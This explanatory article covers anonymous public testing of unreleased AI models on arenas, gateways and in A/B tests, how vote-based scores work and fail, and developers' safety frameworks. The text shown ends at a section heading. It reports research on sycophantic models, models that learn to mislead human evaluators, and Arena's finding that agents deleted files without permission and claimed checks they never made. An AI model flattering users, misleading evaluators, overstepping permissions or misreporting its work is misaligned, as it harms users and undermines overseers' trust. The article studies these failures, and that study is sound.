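# Anonymous public testing of unreleased AI models: what it shows and what safety review it needs

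## How unreleased models are tested on the public without their names

Anonymous public testing means letting ordinary users try an AI model before its official release without telling them which company built it. Developers have done this on public websites since at least April 2024, first with chatbots and later with coding models and image and video generators. Users get free access to the model, and the developer gets their prompts and sometimes their votes on which answers they liked.

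On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a gateway that lets programmers use models from many companies through one account. The listing named no developer, but the model belonged to Xiaomi, best known for its phones, as The Standard reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Reuters tried the model out for a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Asked who had made it, the chatbot replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale, and my context window length." In other replies it described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot reports the same cut-off date, so people had guessed that DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, was quietly testing its next release.

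Hunter Alpha was an early test version of a model that Xiaomi then launched as MiMo-V2-Pro. Developers would call it a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model at one point in its training that they can run and test like a finished model. A training project produces many checkpoints and, near the end, often variants as well. Variants are versions of the same model that usually differ only in the last stages of training. For example, the developer may tune their tone with different sample conversations. The provider is the company or laboratory that builds a model and submits it for testing, in this case Xiaomi.

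A provider can test an unreleased model anonymously in its own product, on a site where visitors vote on models, or, as Xiaomi did, on a gateway. The venue determines who uses the model, how much they know about it and what the provider learns.

### Inside the provider's own product

The oldest method is the A/B test, which web companies used for page layouts and prices long before chatbots existed. The provider sends requests from a small, random share of users to the new model and keeps everyone else on the old one. Both groups see the same product name. Over some days or weeks, the provider compares how many answers get a thumbs-up, how often people ask for a second attempt, and how many people come back the next day. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the model.

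Some products also show a user two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This gives the provider the user's stated preference as well as a record of their behaviour.

Users in an A/B test normally know nothing about it beyond any mention of experiments in the terms of service. The provider decides how long the test lasts and keeps all the data, including full conversations linked to accounts and their history. Outsiders seldom learn that a test took place. They know about the one before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o mainly because OpenAI had to withdraw the update and explain why.

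The length of exposure matters for safety. Someone in the test group may talk to an unfinished model about private things for weeks, under a product name they already trust, while a visitor to a voting site may see only one of its answers.

### In an arena

An arena is a website where visitors compare models and vote. The best-known one started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

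Each comparison on such a site is called a battle. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie, and then the site reveals the names, using a codename for any unreleased model. Hiding which model wrote an answer until the user has judged it is called blinding, a term from medical trials. The site's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 it had hosted more than 700 million conversations and collected more than 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though not every conversation is a battle.

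Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, counts a model as unreleased if its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) are not open and the model is not available through a public service or programming interface. Under this policy, Arena adds each unreleased model under its own anonymous label and gathers votes, with no limit in days, until the model's rating settles or the provider withdraws it. A rating takes at least 1,000 votes to settle, and typically more. Arena then sends the results privately to the provider and takes the model down.

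Once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, nobody can pause or stop the process, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The provider of an unreleased model can withdraw after seeing a poor result, which then never appears on the public leaderboard. Providers may also enter several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", but the policy gives no number for those constraints. If a provider later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in.

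Besides the score, the provider receives conversations from the test after software removes personal details. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* described the results as the rating plus samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current text doesn't specify a percentage.

Every battle on the site must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles. Because they would supply only one of the two answers in each, they could write at most 40% of the answers that visitors read in battles. The actual share may be much lower.

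The first of those rules also means that visitors never compare two unreleased models directly. A provider with two variants on the site has to infer which is better from how each one did against public models.

The rules also change. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in its version of 30 April 2026, had the same 20% floor and 1,000-vote minimum as the current version. It also said that the provider of a public model could choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. The current version omits that statement. Comparing scores from different months therefore requires checking which rules applied.

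### From votes to a score

Models on the site meet different opponents, so a raw percentage of wins would reward whoever had the easier ones. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength *w* and supposes that A beats B with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). An Arena score is that strength on a logarithmic scale, 400 × log10(*w*) plus a constant. Putting the scores into the first expression gives:

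P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

Chess players will recognise the curve from Elo ratings. Only the difference between two scores matters, and the constant can be anything.

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside. For a gap of 17 points, the same steps give about 52%, so about 48 of every 100 votes would still go to the lower-ranked model. A 17-point lead can put one model several places above another on a crowded leaderboard, but most visitors would never notice the difference in use.

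Software calculates the scores by finding the set of numbers that makes all the recorded votes most likely. This method can place two variants on one scale even if they were never compared directly. If the first variant scores 100 points above a public model and the second scores 100 points below it, the gap between them is 200 points, and the formula predicts that the first would win 76% of the time. The prediction assumes that quality runs along a single line, so that a model that beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one. A model that is excellent at code and dull at conversation fits this assumption badly.

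Arena also reweights the battles so that the scores do not depend on how often the site chose each pairing, but this cannot correct for who voted.

A minimum of 1,000 votes is ample for detecting large gaps between models, but not small ones. For two equal models, 1,000 votes measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level, or about 22 points on the Arena scale. A variant that is 17 Arena points better than a public rival could easily look no better after 1,000 votes, and it would take roughly 1,600 for the expected result to be distinguishable from an even split at the same level. Comparing two variants' scores is noisier still, because each score has its own error.

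### On a gateway

OpenRouter calls its anonymous listings stealth models. It announced the first one open to all its users on 3 April 2025, in *"Stealth" model* (2025). The model, codenamed Quasar Alpha, was free to use. OpenRouter told users that it came from "one of the model labs", that the lab had optimised it for coding, and that it could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In the same post, OpenRouter warned them that it would log all prompts and outputs so that it and the lab could study how people used the model.

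The provider gives the gateway access to the model, and the gateway lists it under a codename. Any user can then select it in a chat window or enter its codename in their own software. Users do not compare two answers or vote. The provider learns from the logs, from how much people use the model and from what they write about it. OpenRouter asked Quasar Alpha's users to leave comments in a Discord channel. The April 2025 announcement gave no end date, so users who had built something on the model had no assurance that it would still be available the following week.

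A stealth model hardly counts as unreleased under Arena's definition, since anyone with an OpenRouter account can call it through a public interface. It is still unreleased in the ordinary sense, because no public service offers it under its own name.

Gateway users know more than people in an A/B test, since they chose an experimental model. They may also have more at stake. Many connect the gateway to a coding agent, a program in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. A bad answer there may change somebody's project, whereas in an arena battle it is only text that the visitor can vote down.

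### The anonymous models so far

A model called gpt2-chatbot made the practice famous. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) described finding it on 29 April 2024, unlabelled and undocumented, in a drop-down menu on Chatbot Arena. He called the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". He found the model comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, and in some cases better. In one test, he asked it who Simon Willison was, and its answer had fewer invented details and more correct ones than those of earlier models.

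A day later, Willison (2024) quoted the LMSYS policy that allowed it. The policy defined an unreleased model in almost the same words that Arena uses now. Chatbot Arena soon removed the model, and about a week later two apparent variants appeared, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", as ZDNET reported in *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?*.

*gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) identified the model's maker from an error message, which exposed details of OpenAI's platform when the model received too many requests. By then visitors could no longer select the model and could only encounter it by chance in a battle. This improved the test, because people who pick a model from a menu know which model wrote the answer. On 13 May OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version of it on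 the site.

| When | Codename | Where | Model and maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | gpt2-chatbot | Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o, OpenAI |
| April 2025 | Quasar Alpha | OpenRouter | GPT-4.1, OpenAI |
| August 2025 | nano-banana | LMArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google |
| February 2026 | Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | GLM-5, Zhipu |
| March 2026 | Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | MiMo-V2-Pro, Xiaomi |
| April 2026 | Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter | Ling-2.6-flash, Ant Group |
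| April 2026 | HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis | HappyHorse, Alibaba |

The 2026 entries come from *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). HappyHorse, the only video model among them, appeared with no launch event or company name on the Video Arena of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For a time it ranked first, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, two of China's largest video companies. Several days after it began attracting attention, Alibaba said the model was its own. The Alpha series has continued since, with Ox Alpha appearing in August.

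These famous cases don't show how common the practice is. Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests on its site by April 2025, alongside about 400 public models. Nobody wrote about most of those tests.

### Why developers want such tests

The first reason developers test unreleased models on the public is to get real prompts. Questions from a fixed test end up in training data, and a good score may then reflect memorization. Users keep asking new questions, and they also bring whole jobs. According to 极客公园, a team learns from laboratory benchmarks whether its model can solve exam problems, and from outside developers whether it can do the work, including whether it stalls in a real codebase, calls the wrong tool, loses sight of the goal in a long task or becomes unreliable at busy hours.

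The tests also give a provider early warning of faults, so it can fix or drop a codenamed model before putting its own name on the product. LMArena gave a similar reason for its codenames, saying that they help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". The usage logs also show which customers might pay for a model, and for what.

Anonymous testing is also meant to reduce the influence of brand, since people forgive a company they like and may never try one they have not heard of. OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah said of Quasar Alpha that his company and the lab wanted to see how people would use and judge the model without knowing who had made it. Hiding the maker works reasonably well in an arena battle. It works less well on a gateway, because users immediately try to identify the maker from how the model splits a sentence into tokens, its error messages and the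 phrases it favours in Chinese. Users guessed the wrong company for Hunter Alpha, so for about a week some of them thought they were judging a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's reputation affected their judgement instead of the real maker's.

The hunt is also free advertising, so providers are unlikely to mind it. GeekPark argues that several Chinese companies are known abroad but their models aren't used there, and that more developers will click on a free model with a mysterious codename than on one with the company's name. A change at the top of a video leaderboard is news in itself. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, called her company's release "a quiet ambush", but added that nobody had planned it that way.

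Publicity about a codename weakens blinding, because the more people discuss it, the more testers have an opinion of the model before they try it. A provider that wants unbiased evidence would do better to use a dull label and give no hints.

### Who pays for the ranking

Arena was a student project with no income for its first two years. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling a service called AI Evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Customers get detailed analyses of visitors' feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery dates, according to LMArena. Sales reached an annual rate of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, The Next Web reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October 2026 investors added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according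 to the Chinese news site ITHome (IT之家) in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

The company that ranks the models earns its money from the companies that make them, which also quote its rankings when they launch products. Credit-rating agencies are also paid by the firms whose bonds they rate, and before 2008 concern for their reputations did not stop them from rating mortgage bonds far too highly.

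In response, Arena has publicly committed to evaluating every model by the same method with no preferential treatment, keeping the leaderboard free, and reserving a good part of its traffic for public and open models. It has published its ranking code and some of its data so outsiders can check the leaderboard. It also has a strong interest in being believed, because its business depends on customers trusting its rankings.

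These are serious protections against a customer buying a better score, but they do less to limit how many variants a provider tests. Angelopoulos told the news site TechCrunch that customers pay for what they consume, and the investment research firm Sacra describes revenue as growing with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that a customer runs. Every extra variant could therefore be worth money to Arena, which also sets the limit on variants. Arena can treat every customer alike and still have a reason to set that limit high. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does so for that reason. Anyone can recompute the leaderboard from the published data, but the results of pre-release tests go privately to the provider, and the public policy mentions no fee that would show which tests belong to a paid contract.

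Competition may make it harder for an arena to keep strict limits on variants, because a provider that finds them too tight can take its models and its money to another arena. Design Arena, another voting site, was already selling private evaluations to the same laboratories as Arena by June, when The Next Web wrote that Arena had no direct competitor left after a rival called Yupp closed in March. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's sales reached an annual rate of $60 million in July 2026.

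## What votes and usage figures measure

Before running any of these tests, a provider should write down the question it hopes to answer. A battle shows only which of two answers one visitor preferred, on one prompt, soon after reading them. An Arena score summarises thousands of such choices. Companies and journalists often infer more than this from the score, for example that the higher-ranked model is more accurate or safer.

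Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and she gets two answers. She prefers the one that is clear and takes her side. It may still get the law wrong, and she probably can't tell, since she had to ask. Whether it does her lasting good depends on what happens over the next few months, such as whether she gets the money back. If she asks for help forging a receipt, a safe model will refuse and probably lose her vote.

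A user's vote records her preference at first reading. It reflects correctness, lasting benefit and safety only as far as she can judge them from the response, which varies a great deal with the task. For example, a programmer can run the code, and someone who wanted a shorter email can see whether it is shorter.

A thumbs-up in the provider's own product is also an opinion about an answer, usually given without a second answer for comparison. The user may have tried the advice before rating it, which is an advantage. But many people never rate answers, so the figure covers only those who felt strongly enough to do so.

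Return visits come closer to measuring lasting benefit, because people tend to come back to things that help them. But they also come back out of habit, because their employer pays for the product, or because they enjoy talking to the model. Other usage figures are just as ambiguous. A long conversation, for example, can mean that the user is absorbed or that the model keeps failing. Random assignment in an A/B test can show that the new model caused a change in these figures, but not whether the change benefited anyone.

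### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

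If a provider had run an A/B test of those two models, its ratings and probably its return visits would have gone up, and none of its usual figures would have gone down. Something similar happened before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

People reward agreement in ordinary preference data too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. It used a language model to label the features of each answer, then a regression to find which features predicted the winner. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to about 42 points on the Arena scale, enough to move a model several places.

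Confidence has a similar effect. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people notice fewer factual errors in text with an assertive tone. Training a model on human approval can make its errors even harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had answered a reading question or solved a programming problem correctly. Training on human feedback made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. An arena visitor who votes after a quick read is even less likely to notice errors.

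Heavy use is also weak evidence that people are better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned types of conversation but not the amount of use, so some people may have used it more because they were already lonely.

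### Style control

Longer answers tend to win as well, and this bias is easier to deal with because software can count words. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced a correction called style control, which Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang described in *Does Style Matter?*. The Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers:

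log-odds that A wins = 0.00576 × (score of A − score of B) + *b* × (difference in length) + *c* × (difference in formatting)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and 0.00576 converts Arena points into that unit. Without the terms for length and formatting, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The software estimates the scores and the coefficients *b* and *c* together. It can separate them because the same two models meet many times, and which one writes the longer answer varies. If models win more often when they write more, the software attributes those extra wins to length. A model's score then estimates how it would do against rivals whose answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

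Li and colleagues counted the tokens, headings, list items and bold text in each answer. For each feature, they divided the difference between two answers by their total, then rescaled the result so that one unit was one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes, an advantage of 43 Arena points. Formatting had little effect after accounting for length. When they corrected the rankings for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up.

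Adjusting for length can reverse the order of two models. If a wordy model wins 54% of its votes against a terse one, its log-odds are ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16, a lead of 28 points. If its answers are always one unit longer, with the same formatting, length accounts for 0.249 of the log-odds, which leaves 0.16 − 0.249 = −0.089. The terse model then leads by 15 points, and the formula predicts that it would win 52% of votes if both wrote at the same length.

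Both rankings are valid. The uncorrected score predicts which model visitors will choose, while the corrected score is more useful to a provider that wants to know whether a new variant improved or just gives longer answers.

The correction can also be too large, because some long answers win by covering more of what the user asked, and the regression still attributes that benefit to length. The coefficient is also an average over many kinds of prompt. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

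Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of single-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the equation.

Flattery and confident error are harder to adjust for than length or formatting, because software can't simply count them. An answer such as "You're right, and your landlord is breaking the law" is short, has no bullet points and may be false. Style control doesn't remove the advantage such an answer gains from flattery and confidence, so the model's higher score looks like a sign of quality.

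### Checking the facts separately

In July 2026 Arena began measuring accuracy directly, because checking claims by hand is slow and voters may not do it. It sampled about 130,000 battles from its text arena and 40,000 from its search arena, split the answers into single claims, and kept those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an accurate answer and beats an inaccurate one.

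About 87% of the claims in the text arena were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult subjects, so the real share may be lower, but voters must still see such answers often. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters liked a model and how accurate it was, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the best-liked models lost points as accuracy counted more toward the score. Anthropic's models were generally better liked, and OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. This is strong evidence against treating a rank based on votes as a rank for accuracy, particularly because Arena has an incentive to defend its votes.

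Arena now offers a combined ranking that by default gives votes 75% of the weight and factuality 25%. Visitors have to switch it on in a menu, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), so most people who quote a rank are probably still quoting one that leaves out factuality. The factuality check also skips any claim that a web search can't settle, so it can penalise a false statement about tenancy law but not a one-sided judgement that the landlord is a bad person.

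### Who votes, and on what

Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, but they are not a random sample of people who use chatbots. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called them "a large community of model enthusiasts". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from a public log from 2023 and 2024, and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of them. About 57% of the prompts were in English. In 86% of cases the conversation was a single exchange, so the voter had little chance to find out whether the advice worked.

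The prompts differ from everyday use as well. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that programming made up 4.2% of messages on the product's consumer plans. Arena reported that writing and debugging code made up 26% of tasks during one week of 2026 in Agent Mode, the part of its site where models carry out jobs with tools. The difference in audience doesn't explain the whole gap, because people also bring different work to an agent than to a chatbot. Still, a provider whose customers mostly want help with letters and recipes should not assume that Arena's voters want the same things.

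A popular model can even change who visits the site and what they ask for. A Google image model, first known to the public by the codename Nano-banana, drew so many visitors in summer 2025 that requests for pictures turned up in the vision arena, which is for questions about images. The models there could not produce images, and Arena had to filter the requests out.

One partial remedy is to read the leaderboard for the relevant field. Arena has separate rankings for eight occupational areas, including medicine and law, and one for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts in November 2025. Each of these rankings is based on fewer votes, so its margins of error are wider. A provider's own A/B test reflects real use better because its participants are the provider's actual users, doing their own tasks.

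### Voters' standards have risen

Chen and colleagues asked whether people judge the same models more harshly than they used to. They took votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only those comparing models that should not have changed in that period, such as dated versions from OpenAI and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Voters could choose a winner, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers tracked each pair's share of "both are bad" votes from month to month, comparing each pair only with itself.

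The share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early period and a late one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts can't explain all of the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Changes in who voted can't explain all of it either, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who cast their first vote in 2024 were also harsher than newcomers in 2023. The most likely reason is that better models had raised everyone's expectations. However, the log contains no text and identifies voters only by network address, so subtler changes in what people asked could still account for part of the rise.

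Choices between two answers were much steadier. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend during 2024. It fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.

Approval rates from different months are therefore hard to compare. If a provider's thumbs-down rate rises over six months, the model may have become worse, or users may have become pickier. To separate the two, the provider can run the old and new models in the same weeks, as a proper A/B test does, or keep one unchanged model in every test as a baseline. Chen and colleagues corrected for drift in the Arena data by estimating it for each of 18 models from battles that did not involve that model, then subtracting it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

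Arena scores are safer to compare because they rest on choices between answers, but changes in voters' standards can still affect them. Ranking software can count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings. If a model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and 65% of voters name one, its lead is about 76 points. If voters become harder to please and only 50% name one, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though neither model has changed and no voter has switched from one to the other. The models stay in the same order, but a gap of a given size may not mean the same thing two years later. The study's data end in August 2024, and the drift may have slowed since then.

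### The case for votes

Votes still have advantages over most alternatives. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so memorised answers are little help. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which mainly criticises the site for treating providers unequally, grants that fresh, open-ended questions can keep pace with improving models. Some prompts recur, so the site discards surplus copies of the most common ones. By its own count in July 2025, this removed about 10% of all votes.

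Blinding also helps. Arena protects it by discarding votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. These votes make up less than 4% of the total.

Careful judges mostly agree with the crowd. For their 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, asked experts to judge a sample of battles again, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each. The experts agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The test was easy because every battle set GPT-4 Turbo against a clearly weaker model. Agreement is likely to be lower among the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard, where providers most want to know which model is better.

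Sometimes a provider needs to know which response people prefer. A condolence letter, for example, has no single correct tone, and the person who asked for it can judge the tone better than any test can measure it.

### Scoring agents by what happens

Votes work less well when a model does a long task instead of writing an answer, because few people will inspect two sets of edits to forty files and say which is better. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, and software records how the session goes.

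The ranking initially used five signals. Two were whether users pressed approve or disapprove and whether they wrote more praise than complaints. A third, steerability, was whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. The last two came from the computer the agent was working on, and were how many more commands the agent needed to recover from a failed one and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

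For each of the five signals, the software takes a model's average result across its sessions and subtracts the average over all models, counting every model equally. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, as in an A/B test. The software gives recent sessions more weight and ranks the models by the average of their five differences.

Signals from the computer, such as whether a command failed, add information that votes lack, because flattering the user doesn't change them. Approval and praise are still first impressions, though of a piece of work and not just a paragraph. A user who thanks the agent and downloads a financial report may find a mistake in it a month later.

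Some early definitions also rewarded the wrong thing. Steerability covered only the turns after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right earned nothing. In September 2026 Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. In October it replaced recovery time with the number of failures per command, because a model that never failed had been getting no credit. Many models changed position in the rankings as a result. Arena revised its definitions again on 18 November, so agent scores from summer and winter do not measure the same thing.

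An AI judge now decides which failed commands were the agent's fault. It works better than the rules it replaced, which flagged some correct tests as failures, but AI judges have their own biases. In a separate comparison, Arena (2026) found that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers.

The Alignment Index, which Arena announced on 8 October 2026, comes closest to measuring safety. It scores agents on signs of failure in real sessions, including unauthorized actions and what Arena calls deceptive completion, such as presenting unfinished work as finished. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena reported that leading models still sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made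 checks they had never made.

Votes would often miss these failures, since a user who believes the false claim has no reason to complain. The index is less useful for rare disasters. Ninety thousand sessions across 27 models is about 3,300 per model. A failure that happens once in 100 sessions would show up about 33 times, but one that happens once in 10,000 probably wouldn't show up.

The index also leaves out much of what safety means. Arena (2026) describes it as measuring how well models "act in line with human intent", and a model that forges a receipt for the tenant is doing what she intended. The evidence also comes from real users, so a deletion is counted only after someone has lost their files. A provider can use the index to compare agents that people already use, but needs other evidence before giving an unreleased model to the public.

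## Safety review before the first outside user

Most of that evidence has to come from a safety review, which means testing the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and checking its safeguards, before anyone outside the company uses it. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harm, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. Some laws apply, as the next section explains, but otherwise whether a review happens depends on the provider's own rules, because Arena's published rules don't call for one.

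### What Arena asks for

Arena's policy sets conditions on names, votes and availability. For example, a provider that wants a public score before a model's official release must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and keep it available for at least 30 days. The policy doesn't require a provider to test the model for safety, describe its safeguards or name an emergency contact. The version Arena published in April 2026 didn't require these either.

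Arena says in its *FAQ* that codenamed models are "still in development" and can join the leaderboard if they meet "the company's criteria for public release" and Arena's own requirements. Visitors may therefore be using a model before its maker has decided whether it is fit for public release.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) also states that the company "does not review, approve, monitor, endorse" the third-party services on its site, which include the AI models. Users accept the answers "as is" and at their own risk. A user who has paid nothing can usually claim no more than $100, though the cap does not apply to death or injury caused by Arena's negligence.

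Most websites have terms like these, and Arena could hardly run biosecurity tests on several hundred unreleased models. Its private contracts with providers may also require more than its public policy does. But Arena already collects written confirmation that two models are identical, and with almost no extra effort it could also collect a statement of who reviewed the model for safety and when.

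### What developers' own rules cover

Large developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most promises in them take effect at "deployment" or "release", so it matters whether a week on Arena under a codename counts as either.

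OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to an answer. It lists the deployments that need evaluations beforehand, which include every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally", any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, and any significant change in how people can use an existing model. The list doesn't mention previews, A/B tests or anonymous tests. On a plain reading, a codenamed test of a new frontier model is external deployment, since outsiders are using it. But a manager in a hurry could argue that OpenAI plans to deploy only the final model, and that putting an early checkpoint on Arena is part of developing that model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, rules on unclear cases.

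The gap is wider for small updates. OpenAI's list covers them only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which the company can't know until it has tested them. OpenAI also says that a model fine-tuned from one below its "High" danger level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That is reasonable for weapons and hacking, because training on a few thousand examples of friendlier conversation is unlikely to teach a model virology. But the same training could easily make the model agree with a user's delusions.

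The framework was never meant to catch that kind of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Models in scope still go through evaluations before deployment. But OpenAI argues there that many risks of manipulation are better handled by monitoring after deployment, so some users encounter the problem first. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

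In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023 (Ana Maria Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, The Next Web, 2026). In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI sorted its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A public test under a codename fits only the external deployment stage.

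Google's wording has improved. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) promised "general availability deployment" only after a governance body had approved the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That promise did not cover tests before general availability. The next month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety results. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In version 3 of its framework, in September 2025, Google promised a risk assessment for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", which could well be an anonymous test.

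The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (2026). One critic, frontierrisk, objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google still doesn't say when it would involve outside experts or what information it would give them.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on documents called Risk Reports and sets rules for their scope, their timing and the access outside reviewers get. Those rules determine whether a codenamed test needs a new report first.

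Meta and xAI also attached their conditions to release or deployment in their 2025 frameworks. Meta said it would not release a model that it judged high-risk and would restrict access to a core research team, which would rule out any public test, including an anonymous one. xAI required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before deployment, but a model could meet that condition and still respond badly to someone in trouble.

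Any of these companies could settle the matter with one sentence stating that use by anyone outside the company and its contracted testers counts as external deployment.

### How long outside evaluators get

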